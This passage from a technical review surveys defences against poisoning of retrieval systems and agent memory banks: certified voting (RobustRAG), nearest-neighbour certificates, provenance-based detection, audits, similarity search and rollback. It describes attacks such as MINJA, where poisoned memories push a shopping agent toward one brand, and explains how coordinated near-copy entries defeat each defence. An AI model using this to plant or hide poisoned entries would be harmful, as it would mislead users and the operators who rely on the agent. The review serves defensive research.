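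For multiple-choice questions, the model can answer from each passage and take a vote. The k′ malicious passages push out the k′ lowest-ranked legitimate ones, leaving k − k′. The winning answer is certified if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′,

counting only the remaining legitimate passages. Suppose nine legitimate passages remain, six of them for Everest and two for K2, with one abstention. The lead is four, and one malicious vote can only reduce it to three.

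Free-text answers need another method, since "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest" are different strings. RobustRAG counts keywords across the separate answers, keeps those that reach a threshold, and has the model write a final answer from only these keywords. With a threshold of two and one malicious passage, any word found in at least two legitimate answers is kept, and a word found in none, such as "Fuji", is dropped. The attacker can affect only whether words found in exactly one legitimate answer are kept. To certify a query, Xiang and colleagues generate the final answer for every combination of those words and use the worst result. They don't attempt this if there are more than 15 such words.

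On RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. It was certified to answer 38% correctly whatever the malicious passage contained. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

None of this helps when the attacker fills every retrieved place, as Pathak and Sharma's coordinated documents did against the hub filter. With ten places, the voting rule can tolerate at most four malicious passages, and only if at least five of the six legitimate ones give the same answer and none gives a different one. If all ten are malicious, the vote is unanimous, which makes the false answer look as well supported as possible. SMSR also fails, because every draw from a fully poisoned pool contains poison. Retrieving 20 candidates instead of ten helps only until the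 attacker adds ten more near-copies.

Sharma argues that RobustRAG's certificate doesn't suit agent memories, because a persistent attacker can plant entries in every group. SMSR also needs a limit on the number of poisoned candidates. With only one poisoned candidate, isolating each passage gives certainty if the legitimate passages agree, whereas SMSR's bound still allows a 10% failure rate. However, drawing five entries at a time lets the agent combine facts from several of them.

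More recent methods still rely on limits of this kind. According to Sharma, ReliabilityRAG (2025) identifies which documents contradict each other and looks for the largest set without contradictions. If the attacker supplied most of the documents, that set would be the attacker's. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) moves the partitioning to the retrieval stage and gives sufficient conditions for it to work. *PRA-RAG* (preprint, July 2026) aims to avoid RobustRAG's many model calls and instead bounds how far poisoned passages can shift the meaning of the retrieved material. *RAGSentinel* (August 2026) seeks a certifiable consensus based on the passages' geometry.

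Records of origin could make voting more useful by letting the system count one vote per account instead of one per document. Ten documents from one account would then count as one vote, and an attacker would need a separate account for each vote.

### Votes among neighbours and partitions

The entries of a memory bank can vote directly if they carry labels. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved a certificate for classifiers that give an input the most common label among its k nearest neighbours. If the winning label has s₁ votes and the runner-up s₂, the result can't change as long as the number of training examples the attacker has added, altered or removed is at most

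⌈(s₁ − s₂)/2⌉ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. (The limit can be one higher if ties go to the winner.) With eight votes against two, the classifier tolerates two poisoned examples. A third could make it five against five, because a new neighbour with the wrong label also pushes out one with the right label.

The same paper covers classifiers that count every neighbour within a fixed radius, so a new entry doesn't push an existing one out of the vote. If the vote is eight to two, an attacker who can only add entries, which is the usual case for memory banks, would need six to force a tie. That figure comes from counting the votes, not from one of the paper's theorems, and it holds only if the bank doesn't evict old entries to make room. The radius rule also allows the certificate to cover several inputs jointly, since an attacker who could change either of two results may not have enough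 poisoned examples to change both.

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Jia and colleagues used as a baseline, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a vote. Changing a training example can corrupt two classifiers, because the example may leave one part and enter another. With 2,500 parts, a unanimous vote tolerates up to 1,249 corrupted classifiers, and therefore up to 624 changed examples. Another baseline, bagging, trains each classifier on a random sample, so one example can influence many of them.

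Jia and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 1,000 poisoned training examples. The radius rule's certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than DPA's. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned examples, using embeddings from the CLIP encoder raised the certified accuracy of the nearest-neighbour vote by 43.0%, assuming nobody had poisoned the encoder.

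These results depend on very large votes. Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000, close to the number of examples of each digit in MNIST. In a memory bank, a legitimate group of 30 entries would always lose such a vote. A bank of normal examples also has no competing labels, so the only equivalent guarantee is the number of entries an attacker must add to let an outlier pass, which is at most k. Splitting the bank doesn't improve on this. With a majority vote across 21 separate banks, each using only its nearest entry, an attacker would need to add 11 entries, the same as for one bank with k = 11.

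### Entries that arrived together

A coordinated group that fills the results may still be recognisable from its records. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026), an ICML 2026 workshop paper, presents a cascade of two detectors that examines the entries retrieved for a query (four in the main example) before the agent uses them.

The first detector scores a group of entries without using their text. It combines the share of entry pairs written close together in time, the overlap between writers, and the largest share of entries with the same context tag, such as a session. Suppose one account wrote three of the four entries within five seconds in the same session. Three of the six pairs are close in time (0.50), there are two writers for four entries (an overlap of 1 − 2/4 = 0.50), and the largest session share is 0.75. The weighted score is 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so the detector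 flags the group. If a group scores below the threshold, a language model judges each entry's text.

Across 48 combinations of models, search encoders and data collections, the cascade caught 99% of the attacks. The first detector alone also caught 99%, while the language model alone caught 38%, so nearly all of the detection came from the records. The cascade caught 73% of attacks when the attacker used different accounts, and 47% when the attacker also spread the entries over time and sessions. Single poisoned entries are outside its scope.

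Deshmukh and Das write in their abstract that the results are within a proved bound of 8.2%, but according to the slides, the cascade wrongly flagged 9.6% of clean groups. The bound, 0.05 + 1/31 with 30 clean calibration groups, covers only the language model's judgement. The first detector adds its own false alarms, about 5% by design, so the whole cascade could wrongly flag about 13% of clean groups without contradicting the theorem.

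Ordinary work can produce the same pattern. An employee who writes four notes about a new product in one afternoon session scores nearly the maximum on all three measures. The question-answering collections used in the tests don't normally record writers and sessions, so the researchers presumably added these records themselves. The cascade's false-alarm rate on a real shared memory is unknown until someone tests it on one.

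### Tracing harm back to entries

An audit starts from a harmful action that someone has noticed. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) removes one retrieved entry at a time, replays the query and measures how much the harm decreases. It combines this influence score (weight 0.6) with a contradiction score (weight 0.4), which is high for entries that contradict similar entries in the memory. It then deletes the top-ranked entries in one step.

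They tested two versions of MINJA, one of the conversation-based attacks in Gowda's tests. In one, poisoned entries led a shopping agent to buy a particular brand when a customer asked for a toothbrush. In the other, poisoned entries changed the answers to multiple-choice questions containing the word "food". The table gives the range across three language models.

| Task | Contaminated fraction | Attack success after the audit |
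|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0.10 and 0.15 | 0% |
| Shopping | 0.24 | 80–87% |
| Shopping | 0.63 | 97–100% |
| Questions | 0.10 | 0% |
| Questions | 0.20 | 0–10% |
| Questions | 0.25 | 40–70% |
| Questions | 0.50 | 90–100% |

Before the audit, the attack succeeded in 80–83% of shopping trials and 50–70% of question trials. (For one model at a fraction of 0.20, one table in the preprint gives 10% after the audit and another gives 0%.) Deleting the same number of entries at random hardly reduced the attack's success.

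Tan and colleagues attribute the sudden failure to mutual support among poisoned entries. Suppose an agent retrieves five entries, three of them contain the same false instruction, and any one of those three is enough to cause the harm. Removing one leaves two, so the harm remains and each entry gets an influence score of zero. The contradiction score also fails, because the poisoned entries are consistent with their neighbours. An attack that needs two entries together is easier to trace, since removing either one stops it.

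This explanation depends on the number of interchangeable entries near the query, so the limit between 0.15 and 0.24 probably doesn't apply to other stores. Ten near-copies around one query could defeat the influence score in a store of any size. Before each replay, an auditor could instead remove all entries from one account or one day, but this requires a reliable record of where the entries came from.

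The results also depend heavily on the weight given to influence. When it was 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, the attack on the shopping agent still succeeded in 29–40% of trials after the audit. An operator who doesn't know which entries are poisoned would have no obvious way to find the right value. Tan and colleagues assume that the auditor doesn't know the attacker's goal, but their measure of harm in the shopping test checks for the targeted product category and the attacker's product. An auditor might learn these from a customer's complaint, but only after the attack had succeeded.

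### Searching for more of the same

Once an audit has confirmed a few poisoned entries, those entries can help find others. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), an October workshop paper, uses this approach to clean image training sets. On CIFAR-10, it starts with 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. For every other image, SAGE computes the cosine similarity to each of the 22, multiplies each similarity by a scale τ, and takes the exponential as a weight. It removes the image if the two poisons have at least half of the total weight.

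With τ = 13, suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to one poison and 0.6 to the other 21 pictures. The closest poison weighs e^(13 × 0.3), or about 49 times as much as each of the others. The poisons' share is 50/70, or 71%, so SAGE removes the picture. At a similarity of 0.8 the share would be 42%, and the picture would stay. (The paper gives τ as 13.0 in one table and 3.5 in another for what appears to be the same configuration.)

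In every CIFAR-10 test of attacks without a trigger, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. It removed up to 2% of the training set, and between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images. Backdoor attacks still succeeded 13–46% of the time on CIFAR-10.

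The method could apply to a memory bank, since it only compares embeddings, but nobody appears to have tested this. It relies on the poisons resembling each other, as near-copies placed around one query do. An attacker who targets several subjects, however, would leave a separate group at each. To counter feature-space mimicry, the search would also need a second encoder that the attacker hadn't targeted. SAGE used a separate encoder trained on other pictures.

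Text is harder because most encoders are likely to place the entries "The expense limit is $50,000" and "The expense limit is $5,000" close together, so a search that starts from the false one would also find the true one. A reviewer could check the results, but deleting them automatically would be risky. Han and colleagues didn't test text, attackers who adapt to SAGE, or errors among the verified clean pictures.

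### When to restore an earlier bank

Deleting individual entries works when few are poisoned and the audit finds nearly all of them. Suppose an attacker has added 200 entries over ten days, while legitimate users added 50 a day. An audit that finds 95% of the poison leaves ten entries, enough to fill all ten results of one query. Rolling back to the bank from before the attack removes all 200, along with 500 legitimate entries, which the operator can review and add again. Tan and colleagues also suggest rollback or a general clean-up once poisoned entries support one another. Rollback is the better choice if the operator knows roughly when the attack began, if replays show harm that can't be traced to a single entry, or if an attacker has obtained the signing key.

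An attack may begin long before it causes visible harm. *MemPoison* (July 2026), a benchmark, includes entries that do harm only when the agent retrieves them together or when a trigger appears, and these were the hardest for the tested defences to remove. Such entries may sit in the bank for months, so a snapshot from the week before the first complaint may already contain them. If the attack began with the bank's first updates, only the original clean data is safe to restore.

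A rollback needs records that many systems may not keep:

- Dated snapshots of the bank, or a log from which the operator can rebuild it, stored where the agent can't write.
- The writer, session, time and original source of each entry. SMSR's signed log covers the session and the time.
- Evicted entries. In a bank of fixed size, poisoned entries push out legitimate ones, and deleting the poison doesn't bring those back.
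- The entries retrieved for each query, which an audit needs in order to replay it.
- Links from each entry to the entries that influenced it. If the agent summarised a poisoned entry, the summary has to go as well. *MemLineage* records these links in a tamper-evident log, but its guarantee covers only links above a set strength, and a thoroughly reworded summary may fall below it.
- The version of the encoder and the thresholds in use, because embeddings from different encoders aren't comparable.

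The operator can also use these records to undo only part of the history, such as all entries from one account and everything derived from them. This keeps most of the legitimate entries but misses entries from any other accounts the attacker used.

After a full rollback, the operator needs a stricter filter or a manual review before readmitting inputs that arrived after the restore point, because the old filter would admit the same poison again. Restoring the bank also doesn't reverse payments or purchases the agent has already made, so the operator needs a separate log of the agent's actions to find and correct them.
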